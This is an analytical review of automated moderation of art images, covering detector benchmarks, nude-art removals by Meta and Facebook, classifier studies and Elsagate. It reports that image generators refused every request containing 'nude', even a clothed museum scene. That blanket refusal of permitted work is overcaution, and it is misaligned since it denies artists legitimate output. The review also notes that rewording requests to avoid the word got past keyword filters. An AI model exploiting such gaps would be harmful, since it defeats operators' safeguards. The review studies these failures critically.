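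Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts between visual cues. The most relevant one combines the coarse, blurry form of one object with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse form 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Current models can still weigh visual cues quite differently from people, though the study did not repeat the original texture test.

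Prompts that told these three models to use the coarse form raised the figures only to between 56% and 68%, while prompts about written text in a picture worked almost perfectly. The researchers found that the numbers passed from the image-reading part of the model to the language part carried only weak traces of some cues, and they had to train small additions to the image-reading part to get past this limit. A moderator's instruction such as "judge paintings by their content" may fail in the same way, because it cannot restore visual information that never reached the language part. The experiment does not show how often these models misread real paintings, since nobody posts hybrids of this kind.

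### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench*, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, tests safety classifiers. The researchers used 158 unsafe keywords to search LAION-5B for web images and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of them labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third settled disagreements. After dropping the images they could not judge, they had 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe images. The unsafe ones fall into 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, public and personal health, and spam.

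They tested eight detectors. Q16, NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real-world images, and MultiHeaded only on AI-generated ones. The fifth was Stable Diffusion's own filter. The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, are general vision-language models. They gave each of these three models three differently worded prompts per image and used the majority answer. The table gives the F1 scores for sexual content and violence, with a dash where a detector does not cover the category.

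| Detector | Sexual, web | Sexual, AI-generated | Violence, web | Violence, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
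| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

In these two categories, all three detectors trained on real-world images did worse on generated pictures and MultiHeaded did better, as expected under distribution shift. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for Stable Diffusion's filter, because Qu and colleagues do not list a set of labelled photographs used to train it. LLaVA also did much better on generated images, without any training as a safety classifier.

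The pattern holds even less well in the other categories. Q16 scored lower on generated images in five of the nine categories it covers but higher in the other four, including shocking content, where its score rose from 0.630 to 0.836. GPT-4V's overall score fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.707, but its score on political content rose from 0.605 to 0.909. Training on photographs evidently doesn't make a detector worse on every kind of generated image.

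The benchmark also does not compare photographs with art. If LAION-5B resembles the LAION images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined, roughly one in seven of its pictures is a drawing, painting or graphic, and many generated pictures look like photographs. The annotators also set aside 29% of the Lexica pictures and 13% of the web images as impossible to judge, and this may have removed some of the most abstract pictures.

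Unsafe images also make up 36% of the web group and 44% of the generated group, and F1 rises with that share. A detector that finds 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.81 on the web group and 0.83 on the generated group. That difference is too small to explain the large changes in the table, but the mix of safe and unsafe images within a single category may be much more uneven.

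To find out why detectors made mistakes, Qu and colleagues grouped misclassified images by similarity and examined a typical picture from each group. Several of the groups that detectors had wrongly passed as safe showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style. Others were grids of four or nine small pictures, a common format for generated images. Detectors rarely missed realistic nudity in the web images, so artistic style was a plausible cause, which the researchers then tried to test.

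### The oil-painting test

For this test, Stable Diffusion repainted 40 photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant detectors had classified correctly. The generator adds random noise to a picture and then rebuilds it to fit a written prompt. The researchers used six style strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6. A higher strength adds more noise and lets the rebuilt picture differ more from the original. The researchers also arranged each image in 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids.

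The 17 originals that passed the check for altered content had 153 variations, which works out to 102 painted versions and 51 grids. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style became stronger and the grids became larger. Qu and colleagues concluded that painting styles and gr

layouts make detectors trained on real-world images less effective.

The result supports their explanation only weakly, because there were just 17 images and each detector was relevant to only one of the two categories. Even if a detector had judged all 17 and missed four at some strength, a 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate would run from about 7% to 50%. The six painted versions of one photograph are not six independent tests, because they share a subject and composition.

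The choice of images makes some decline almost inevitable. The test used only originals that the detector had already classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100% and could only stay there or fall. Some of those originals probably scored just above the threshold, and any edit, even one with no artistic effect, could have pushed them below it. The test leaves out photographs that the detector missed but might have caught after repainting. It also contains no safe images, so it cannot show whether oil paint causes false alarms.

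Unlike the originals, the painted versions look like oil paintings and were made by an image generator. Qu and colleagues measured more visual noise in generated images than in web images, on the whole, and a detector might react to that noise instead of the brushwork. Museum paintings have brushwork but no traces of a generator, so a platform can't tell from this test how its filter will treat them. The test also covers only oil painting. Riccio and colleagues found that NSFW classifiers flag some artistic styles more often than others, so the results may not hold for anime or ink.

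Strong restyling can also remove the harmful content from a picture. The generator may turn an open wound into a red smudge or cover a naked body with paint that looks like cloth, and a detector is then correct to pass the picture. The researchers checked for altered content, but a picture can keep its subject and still lose much of its gore.

### What a better test would need

A better test would start with scenes chosen without looking at any detector's answers. Each scene would need a harmful and a harmless version, so the tester could measure misses and false alarms. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* shows how to make such pairs. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, uses an image-editing model to change only the offending part of a picture, for example turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then label both versions under five policies, from very permissive to very strict.

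The tester would next produce both versions in several styles, such as oil paint, anime and line drawing. To separate the effect of style from that of AI generation, the tester should also have the generator redraw each photograph as another photograph, at the same strength. If a detector catches the redrawn photograph but misses the painting, style is the likely cause. If it misses both, traces left by the generator are the more likely cause. Human artists should also paint some of the scenes, because their work has the style without those traces.

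People who have not seen the original should label every version, under a policy that states how to treat painted gore or nudity. Otherwise, a detector could be marked wrong for passing a picture that no longer breaks the policy. The number of scenes matters more than the number of versions of each scene. With 400 harmful scenes, a measured miss rate of 24% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, whereas with 17 images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%.

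### Training on generated images

Qu and colleagues' remedy is PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA trained on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. They varied the list of forbidden categories in the prompt during training so that users could later choose which ones to apply. On the remaining 20%, PerspectiveVision's F1 score was 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five other datasets, the reported averages were much closer, at 0.836 and 0.830.

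PerspectiveVision's average score was 0.836, but its scores varied widely between datasets. It scored 0.986 on NudeNet's collection of nudity images but 0.557 on a set of morally positive and negative images. The simple mean of its five scores is 0.815, so the reported average presumably weights some datasets more than others. It did best relative to GPT-4V on 800 AI-generated pictures, scoring 0.675 to GPT-4V's 0.577. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the generated images in its training data.

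A simpler detector from the same study, a set of small final layers trained on top of CLIP, did even better than PerspectiveVision on the UnsafeBench images, scoring 0.859, but averaged only 0.752 on the other datasets. Adding generated images to the training data did not prevent a new distribution shift when the images came from other sources. None of the five outside datasets is a collection of art, so PerspectiveVision's results don't establish that it classifies paintings any better than the detectors it was meant to replace.

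### Moderators that read a written policy

The detectors in UnsafeBench date from 2023 or earlier. Several newer detectors take a written policy as input along with the image. The moderation prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for example, counts artistic nudity as nudity. Such a rule only helps if the model recognizes what a painting shows, and the published tests of these detectors provide little evidence of whether they do.

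Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) describe one such moderator in *LlavaGuard*. The model reads nine categories of rules, each listing what an image may and may not contain, and returns a rating, a category and a written reason. To teach it to follow policy changes, they took unsafe images, rewrote the policy to allow what each showed, and changed the label to safe. The larger version reached 90.8% accuracy on their test images, averaged over safe and unsafe ones, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o.

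Those test images came from the same sources as the training images, web searches and an image database for research on moral judgment, so the figure is weak evidence of how LlavaGuard handles art. In a separate check, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings. That sample mixed ordinary photographs with pictures from Stylebreeder, a collection of AI-generated art, and Helff and colleagues report only one figure for the whole sample. LlavaGuard could be much less reliable on the art without changing the overall figure much.

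Google trained its moderator on a wider variety of styles. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the developers used an automatic system that combined topics, places and image styles into prompts for an image generator. One prompt described a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a market in Marrakech, and another style was pixel art. The system produced about 10,000 training images for each policy, and the developers added 120,000 images from the web. This approach is close to what Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results support. On Google's own test images, ShieldGemma 2 had F1 scores of 0.886 for sexual content and 0.850 for violence, but the paper does not break these down by style, even though the developers had chosen the styles of many images.

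Google also tested ShieldGemma 2 on part of UnsafeBench, after relabelling the images under its own policies. Its violence policy covers only shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, and the number of images labelled unsafe fell sharply. Under the new labels, ShieldGemma 2 flagged about 4% of the images that did not break the violence policy, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4o mini and 59.9% for LlavaGuard. Qu and colleagues define violence more broadly, so a model's error rate can differ greatly between the two sets of labels.

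With the original labels, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports an overall F1 score of only 0.473 for ShieldGemma 2 and 0.436 for QwenGuard-7B, another policy-reading moderator. The paper's own SafeGuard-VL reached 0.722. GPT-4V scored 0.709 in Qu and colleagues' earlier tests, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer paper covers nine of the 11 categories. A moderator's age is therefore a poor guide to its performance. These scores still combine photographs with every kind of artwork.

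Bao and colleagues list artistic styles and abstract representation among the things current detectors handle badly. Their system, VModA, uses a vision-language model to describe the objects in a picture, then the scene, then any implied meaning. A language model then compares these descriptions with the rules. This could help with clearly drawn cartoons whose point is hard to work out. They report accuracy gains of up to 54.3% over existing tools across several kinds of harmful image, but that figure isn't specific to drawings. A platform that hosts anime or comics would need to measure the errors on its own pictures before relying on any of these systems.

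## Nude art removed as pornography

Museums and artists mostly complain about nude art being wrongly blocked, though safety classifiers also sometimes pass a painted nude that a rule forbids. Social networks have blocked a prehistoric figurine, Baroque paintings and contemporary photographs because they show naked bodies. Calling such a decision a mistake requires a way to tell nude art from pornography, and scholars disagree about how to do that.

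### Where art ends and pornography begins

One way to distinguish art from pornography is by intention. Riccio and colleagues quote an Oxford dictionary definition of pornography as explicit sexual material "intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866), a close-up of a naked woman's genitals and torso, is a hard case for this test. A Turkish diplomat in Paris probably commissioned it for a private collection of erotic pictures, presumably for an erotic purpose, but it now hangs in the Musée d'Orsay, which doesn't display it for that purpose. Even if everyone agreed whose purpose counts, a classifier that receives only the picture couldn't apply the test.

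Explicitness is easier to check, because a reviewer can go through a list of visible body parts, but it is an unreliable sign of pornography. The Venus of Willendorf, an 11-centimetre figurine about 30,000 years old, has prominent labia, and few people would call it pornographic. A photograph of a couple under a sheet may be meant only to arouse, even if it shows none of the listed parts.

Other definitions say that pornography reduces someone to a body for the viewer's use, while art presents a person with a point of view. In 2002 the American artist Jack Daws framed a montage of photographs of vulvas from pornographic magazines as a homage to Courbet. Each photograph objectifies a woman, but the montage may be a comment on objectification. Courbet's painting leaves out the woman's face, so it could also count as pornography under these definitions. Riccio and colleagues use objectification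 only to describe typical cases, along with contrasts such as contemplation versus arousal and originality versus formula.

Some philosophers hold that nothing can be both art and pornography, while others hold that the two overlap. Tom of Finland's drawings of muscular gay men support the second view, since he made them to arouse and galleries exhibit them as art. According to Dazed, the artist's foundation complains that Instagram constantly "shadowbans" it, or reduces its visibility without saying so. If the categories overlap, showing that a picture is art doesn't settle whether it is pornography, and a platform needs a rule for pictures that are both.

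### Five disputes and who decided them

On February 27, 2011, the French teacher Frédéric Durand-Baïssas posted a photograph of Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* on Facebook, and a few hours later the company deactivated his account. He sued. In March 2018, a Paris court found Facebook at fault for closing the account without notice or reasons, according to *L'Origine du monde et le devenir de l'art sur un réseau social*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The court did not rule on whether a social network may censor art. It also found no proof "with the necessary rigour" that the painting had caused the closure, according to *French court throws out Facebook 'censorship' case* (2018).

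The court refused to award Durand-Baïssas the €20,000 in damages he wanted (Stapley-Brown, 2018, *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet 'censorship' case*). He had opened a new account the day Facebook closed his original one and later posted the painting there, and Facebook had left it up. His lawyer said the timing of the original closure could not be a coincidence. Facebook called the matter "a simple contractual dispute" (AFP, 2018, *Facebook denies 'censoring' 19th-century vagina painting*). The Art Newspaper reported that the lawsuit ended in 2019 with Facebook donating to a street art group. It remains unknown whether software or an employee closed the original account.

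The removal of the Venus of Willendorf was a clearer error. In December 2017 the Italian activist Laura Ghianda posted a picture of the figurine on Facebook. Facebook removed it and, according to The Art Newspaper, did not restore it after four attempts to appeal. The figurine's owner, Vienna's Natural History Museum, protested, and *Facebook apologizes for censoring prehistoric figurine* (Breitenbach, 2018) reported the company's apology on March 1. A spokeswoman quoted in Artdaily's *Facebook apologises for censoring prehistoric Venus statue* said that an advertisement with the image "should have been approved". Stapley-Brown blamed Facebook's algorithms, but the spokeswoman apologized only for "the error", which could equally mean a reviewer's mistake or a program's.

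Rubens's nudes, by contrast, did break Facebook's rules. In 2018 the tourist board Visit Flanders paid Facebook to promote posts about Flemish painters. Facebook blocked some posts in each of four advertising campaigns, including ones showing works by Rubens and his contemporary Michaelina Wautier. Facebook's advertising policy at the time banned nudes even in art but exempted statues, according to Blooloop, which covers visitor attractions. A detector that applied this policy perfectly would have blocked a Rubens nude and approved the Venus. The policy less clearly explains why Facebook blocked another advertisement, which showed Rubens's *Descent from the Cross*, where the dead Christ wears a loincloth.

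More than a dozen Belgian art officials signed a letter of protest to Mark Zuckerberg, and the tourist board made a video of guards keeping visitors away from the nudes in the Rubens House museum. ArtDependence's *Open Letter from Visit Flanders to Mark Zuckerberg about Rubens' Breasts* (2018) says Facebook first replied, "We are open to discuss this". The New Daily's *Rubens v Facebook in fight over nudity* (2018) called the blocks "automatic censorship", but this was the reporter's description, and Facebook is not known to have confirmed it.

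In a more recent case, Euronews reported that Meta's algorithm flagged images of nude work by the Italian sculptor Jago and reduced the visibility of his profile. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation System Censors Artistic Nude Content by Sculptor Jago* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, relies on that report. Meta allows photographs of nude sculptures, so if the report is accurate, the software misapplied the rule.

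Emma Shapiro, an American artist in Spain, is still in a dispute with Meta over the deletion of her Instagram account, @nipeople. She ran the account for a project in which she turns photographs of nipples that women send her into stickers. Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, reports that Meta suspended the account after she posted a video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. Shapiro appealed through a one-click process that gave her no room to explain, and Meta permanently deleted the account a day later, on December 8, 2025.

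Meta cited its rules on "account integrity", which normally cover spam, impersonation and similar conduct, rather than its rules on nudity. Shapiro's lawyers have complained to the Spanish regulator that Meta broke the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to give clear reasons, a working appeal or a proportionate penalty. She is also using an out-of-court dispute body, as she had recommended to other artists before she lost her account (Shapiro, 2025). The speed of the deletion suggests automation, but it is not publicly known whether software or a person made either decision.

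### Three classifiers and 6,359 pictures

These disputes show that platforms block nude art, but not how often software confuses it with pornography. Riccio and colleagues tested this on three sets of images. The first contains 143 contemporary works showing nudity that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Nearly 80 artists had sent them to Don't Delete Art, a campaign in which Shapiro is active. The second contains 3,173 works from WikiArt, an online art collection, tagged as male or female nudes. The third contains 3,043 recent pornographic images from 15 Reddit forums.

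The researchers ran three publicly available NSFW classifiers on these images. OpenNSFW2 is a version of Yahoo's open nsfw model. NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's model had labelled, then on their own collection. Private Detector comes from the dating app Bumble. The table gives the share of each set that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
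|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 28% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more lenient towards nudity in general and no better at recognizing art. Leniency alone does not explain the difference between the other two classifiers, which caught almost the same share of pornography even though OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes. A platform could therefore spare many paintings and still catch almost as much pornography by choosing a better classifier.

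The three programs disagreed on 83 of the 143 censored works. They all flagged 5 and all passed the other 55. The 5 flagged works were no more explicit than the 55, but the bodies in them tended to be nearer the centre of the picture, with fewer objects and artistic elements around them.

Riccio and colleagues also compared WikiArt works by date and by the sex of the people shown. In each cell, the first figure is the share of female nudes flagged and the second is the share of male nudes flagged.

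| Date of work | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dates | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
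| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both about equally often overall. All three programs flagged the same 81 WikiArt works, and 75 of those (93%) show at least one woman. WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so some imbalance is expected.

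The study's main weakness is its assumption that every artwork is safe. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that some artists deliberately mix art with pornography, but they did not ask people to classify the images, so nobody can tell how many of the flagged works a careful reviewer would also have flagged. The assumption also conflicts with the rules of the platforms that had removed the works. Photographs and photorealistic drawings make up 67% of the censored set, and Meta bans most photographic nudity whether or not it is art. A classifier that flags such a photograph may therefore be applying Meta's rules correctly, even though the researchers count it as an error.

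The censored set also contains only works that a platform had already removed, so it probably has a higher share of difficult pictures than nude art in general. The 21.5% to 47.9% range is therefore not an estimate of how much nude art platforms remove. People outside the companies also don't know how closely the platforms' private models resemble these three. None of the three programs flagged even half of the 143 censored works. Riccio and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved since the removals, or that platforms use stricter models or special policies. Human reviewers or user complaints may also have led to some of the removals.

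### Resemblance to photographs

Classifiers trained on pornographic photographs may be more likely to flag art that resembles those photographs. All three programs flagged a larger share of the censored works, most of them photographic, than of the WikiArt nudes, which is consistent with this explanation. So is the drop in OpenNSFW2's flagging rate for female nudes, from about half of those made before 1800, when painters generally modelled skin with naturalistic light and shade, to about a fifth of those made after 2000.

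All three programs flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, or 21%, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, or 6%. Serebriakova painted naturalistic bodies with soft, rounded shading, while Modigliani flattened and lengthened them. The average for the whole WikiArt set was under 3%, so chance alone would almost never produce 11 works out of 53, and something about Serebriakova's paintings must set off the classifiers. Style may not be the cause, because the two painters also chose different poses and settings, and Riccio and colleagues did not compare works by medium or artistic movement.

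The comparison between the two sets is weaker than it looks. Photographs may dominate the censored set only because platforms ban them and allow paintings. The study reports no separate results for the photographs in that set, so the classifiers might have done just as badly on its paintings. Riccio and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers may have been trained on some of the famous WikiArt images.

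Photographic appearance can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for OpenNSFW2 flagging more than a third of the WikiArt nudes, or for two programs flagging women more often than men. Pornography in any medium often shows a naked woman alone in the centre of a plain picture. Resemblance to pornography therefore seems a better explanation than resemblance to photographs in general, although the two often coincide. A researcher could separate them by photographing and painting the same models in the same poses and seeing which versions a classifier flags.

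### Why retraining failed and text labels did better

Riccio and colleagues then tried training the classifiers on art. They set aside all 143 censored works and 145 images from each of the other sets for testing, and used the remaining WikiArt nudes and pornography for training. They retrained only the final layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, but continued training the whole Private Detector model. They repeated the training five times for each program, using different parts of the data.

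All three then classified more than 95% of the WikiArt and pornography test images correctly. On the censored works, NudeNet's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.3% and Private Detector's from 78.5% to 57.9%, while OpenNSFW2's rose from 52.1% to 57.9%.

This may be because the programs were trained on WikiArt, which is largely paintings, and the Reddit set, which is largely photographs. A program can separate the two by learning to label paintings as art and photographs as pornography. That rule fails on nude art photography, which makes up much of the censored set. It would also explain why Private Detector, initially the most lenient, became much worse on that set. The study did not test whether the programs had learned this shortcut, but the difference between the training images and the censored set is the same kind of distribution shift that affects detectors trained without drawings.

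The second attempt needed no retraining. Riccio and colleagues used CLIP, which can measure how close a picture is in meaning to a phrase. They compared each picture with five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, such as "Porn" and "Obscene Nudity". Each phrase counted toward its own category, and phrases closer to the picture counted more. With all ten phrases, CLIP correctly classified 84.7% of the censored art, 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes and 82.8% of the pornography. Using fewer phrases gave worse results.

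Compared with NudeNet, CLIP wrongly flagged less than half as much of the censored art but missed about four times as much pornography (17.2% versus 4.2%). On the hypothetical platform described earlier, which received 10,000 pornographic photographs and 5,000 nude artworks, replacing NudeNet with CLIP would leave up 970 more artworks and 1,300 more pornographic photographs, assuming the artworks resembled the censored set. Part of CLIP's advantage on art may therefore come from flagging fewer images overall. The study does not test this by comparing the two programs at thresholds that catch the same amount of pornography.

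None of the pornography that CLIP missed showed intercourse, and most of it showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP may have been responding partly to that refinement, which a pornographer can copy. The method also has no phrase for ordinary pictures, so a platform would need another program to find the nudes first.

Riccio and colleagues conclude from the failed retraining that visual information alone is probably not enough to separate art from pornography, but their CLIP result is evidence against this. CLIP improved the results considerably even though the image was its only information about each work. It received the same ten phrases for every picture and no title, caption or artist's name. Captions and account details might improve the results further, particularly for works whose purpose isn't clear from the picture, but the experiment did not test that.

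### Image generators and the word "nude"

Companies that make image generators can block nude art before it is made. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tested three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through a Microsoft service. Of 161 requests, 30 concerned artistic nudity, including famous Western paintings, African tribal art, Indian sculpture, Australian rock art and performance.

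All five systems refused every request containing "nude" or a related word. They refused a reinterpretation of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and even a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Yet some produced new versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, Titian's *Venus of Urbino* and Michelangelo's *David*, with some nudity, when the request avoided the word. Midjourney and the Stability AI models were apparently matching keywords. Their filters on finished pictures let through images that the request filter would have blocked.

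DALL-E 3 was stricter. It blocked, blurred or otherwise restricted the results of 83% of requests for artistic nudity, including several that had passed the first check. OpenAI's rules then prohibited even non-explicit nudity, so many of these refusals followed the stated policy. Stability AI's published rules prohibited only explicit nudity, so its refusal of the museum scene is harder to defend. Riccio and colleagues did not repeat the requests to see how much the results varied, and the companies may have changed these filters since 2024.

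The operator of an image generator has more reason to be cautious about nudity than an art archive does. The operator creates new pictures instead of hosting existing ones, and a tool that can paint a nude Venus can also make fake nudes of real people. Neither reason applies to a scene of clothed visitors looking at a marble statue.

### What removal costs artists

*Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024) includes accounts from 14 visual artists who had experienced censorship online. They described the professional, emotional, financial and artistic consequences of removals and shadowbans, and the researchers call for more transparency and better ways to challenge decisions. For *Caring about queer-feminist artists on social media*, Lingg (2025) interviewed five artists in Austria and Germany about working on Instagram and Facebook, where harassment by other users adds to automated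 discrimination. Interviews like these can explain what censorship does to an artist, but they can't show how many artists it affects, because the researchers chose people affected by the problem.

Part of the financial cost comes from how galleries find artists. The Grapa's *6 Things Every Artist Should Know About Instagram's Censorship of Art* cites a 2023 industry report in which galleries named Instagram as a main way to find new artists, just behind personal recommendations. An artist who loses an account can also lose buyers who would never have searched for the work elsewhere.

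### What the art exceptions cover

Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, the company's current policy for ordinary posts, allows nudity in "real-world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures. It bans most nudity in other photographs, AI-generated images and other digital pictures, even those that look nothing like a photograph. An artist can post an oil painting of a nude, but Meta may remove the same composition if it was painted on a tablet. The policy makes separate exceptions for purposes such as protest, breastfeeding and medical information. It forbids some fetish subjects even in real-world art.

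Hyperallergic's *Leaked Document Lays Out Facebook's Policy on Sex and Nudity in Art* describes internal training material from several years ago that allowed "handmade" nudes and sexual scenes but not digitally created ones. This distinction is a poor measure of artistic value and may be hard to apply with a filter, because a good digital imitation of an oil painting can look exactly like a photograph of a real one. Hyperallergic's *Meta's Anti-Nudity Algorithms Go After AI Artists* reports that Meta's nudity controls now affect artists who depict bodies with AI.

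Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default to prevent the spread of non-consensual and underage material. A photograph doesn't show whether the model agreed to its publication, and it may not show whether the model is an adult. Meta can't check every model's consent, so it has a strong reason to restrict nude photographs, even those taken by artists. That reason is weak for a digital drawing of an imaginary adult, but exempting digital drawings would also let through real photographs disguised with a style filter.

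The policy also restricts visible female nipples but not male ones. In January 2023 the Oversight Board recommended nudity rules that do not discriminate by sex or gender, according to The New York Times' *Meta's oversight board calls for overhaul of nude photo standards* (2023). The current policy still makes the distinction that Shapiro's stickers protest.

Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard for advertisers can forbid nudity that an ordinary post may show, with certain exceptions for art and health. This is partly justified because a museum's advertisements reach people who did not choose to follow it. Meta also cites differences in cultural sensitivity among viewers.

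### Blurring and age limits instead of removal

Meta already uses milder measures than removal for some art. If nudity is the focus of a painting or sculpture, the company shows it only to adults and adds a sensitivity label. It also restricts most real-world art depicting sexual activity to adults.

These measures reduce the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a platform assigns a cost of 1 to leaving up a pornographic picture and the same cost to removing an artwork. It estimates that blurring a picture and limiting it to adults costs 0.3 if the picture is pornography, because some people will still see it, and 0.2 if it is art. For a picture with probability p of being pornography, the expected costs are:

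- leaving it up: p
- removing it: 1 − p
- blurring it: 0.3p + 0.2(1 − p)

With these invented numbers, blurring is best when p is between about 22% and 73%. A platform that could only remove pictures or leave them up would have to remove every picture with p above 50%, including many artworks.

The calculation depends on p being accurate for art. If a classifier gives a Titian a 95% chance of being pornography, the painting will still be removed. Blurring also does little for someone whose intimate photograph an abuser has posted without their consent, because any adult can click through the blur. Removal remains the right response to such images. Blurring is most useful for paintings and sculptures, where this risk is usually much lower.

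Reducing a post's visibility, even without removing it, can hide the work from the people it is meant for. A document on the Oversight Board's website, concerning posts that raise awareness of violence, accepts warning screens and age limits as legitimate but objects to barring the posts from recommendations. Artists may also not know there is a shadowban to appeal. As ELLIS Alicante's *Art Censorship on Social Media* explains, users find it hard to tell whether a platform has hidden their work or other people aren't interested.

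Age limits also require platforms to know how old their users are. In April 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's measures to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram "do not seem to be effective", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta 'doing very little' on age restrictions* (2026). However, Dazed reports that many people think Britain's new age verification requirements are making things worse for artists online. Age limits also prevent a 16-year-old art student from seeing online a Rubens that school groups can see in a museum.

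Shapiro (2026) warns in *Meta and YouTube's recent losses in youth social media addiction cases* that court defeats in California and New Mexico over harm to young users could lead platforms to limit more art. A company that fears liability for showing a child a sexual image, and expects little penalty for hiding a painting, has a reason to set a low threshold for restricting images even if its classifier improves.

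## Disturbing cartoons aimed at children

A platform can also make the opposite mistake and recommend a violent or sexual video to children because it is a cartoon. Its software may correctly recognize Peppa Pig and a syringe but still classify the video as suitable for toddlers because of the pig. The harm depends largely on the audience, since an adult may enjoy a gruesome parody of *Peppa Pig* that would terrify a three-year-old expecting the real programme. Exempting cartoons from a rule on graphic violence, as Meta does, is much harder to defend when the viewers are small children.

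### Elsagate

The best-known case is "Elsagate", a 2017 scandal named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Videos on YouTube showed Elsa, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and other familiar characters hurting each other, stealing alcohol, drinking urine or acting out sexual situations. *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* (Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila, 2019) reports that such channels had existed since 2014, but that most people heard of them only when "Elsagate" became a popular hashtag. Some of the videos reached YouTube Kids, the company's app for young children, according to SiliconANGLE's *YouTube hikes efforts to stamp out creepy videos aimed at children* (2017).

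Nobody has established who made most of these videos or why. Ishikawa and colleagues suspect the videos prepare children for grooming, but acknowledge there is no reliable evidence for this. Advertising income is a simpler explanation.

The uploaders copied the titles, tags and thumbnails (preview pictures) of real children's shows. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) explains that a video's tags determine which searches it appears in, and its title affects whether YouTube recommends it beside other children's videos. Among the Elsagate-related videos examined, 79% of those with "peppa" in the title were disturbing, as were 63% of those with "elsa". These shares are high because the researchers searched for phrases from a Reddit forum that reports such videos. Harmless cartoons had the same words and tags, so a filter that blocked those terms would have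 removed harmless cartoons as well as disturbing ones.

In *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families*, Wright (November 2017) described a growing trend of content on YouTube that "attempts to pass as family-friendly, but is clearly not". YouTube promised faster enforcement, and CBS News' *YouTube outlines "approach to protect families" following criticism* lists other measures, including removing advertisements from inappropriate videos aimed at families. YouTube suspended more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *YouTube ups crack down efforts on child-exploiting videos* (2017). In December, YouTube (2017) announced that it had begun training machine-learning systems for child safety.

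When Papadamou and colleagues checked their sample in May 2019, only 20.5% of the disturbing videos had disappeared from YouTube, although the average one was two and a half years old. That figure may overstate enforcement, because it includes videos that uploaders deleted themselves, and almost 10% of the suitable videos had disappeared too. It may also understate enforcement, because the sample excludes everything YouTube had deleted before the researchers began collecting.

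### The first detectors

Papadamou and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,797 videos. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labeled each video as disturbing, restricted, irrelevant or suitable for children aged one to five. A sexually explicit video counted as disturbing if it targeted toddlers and as restricted otherwise. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.60.

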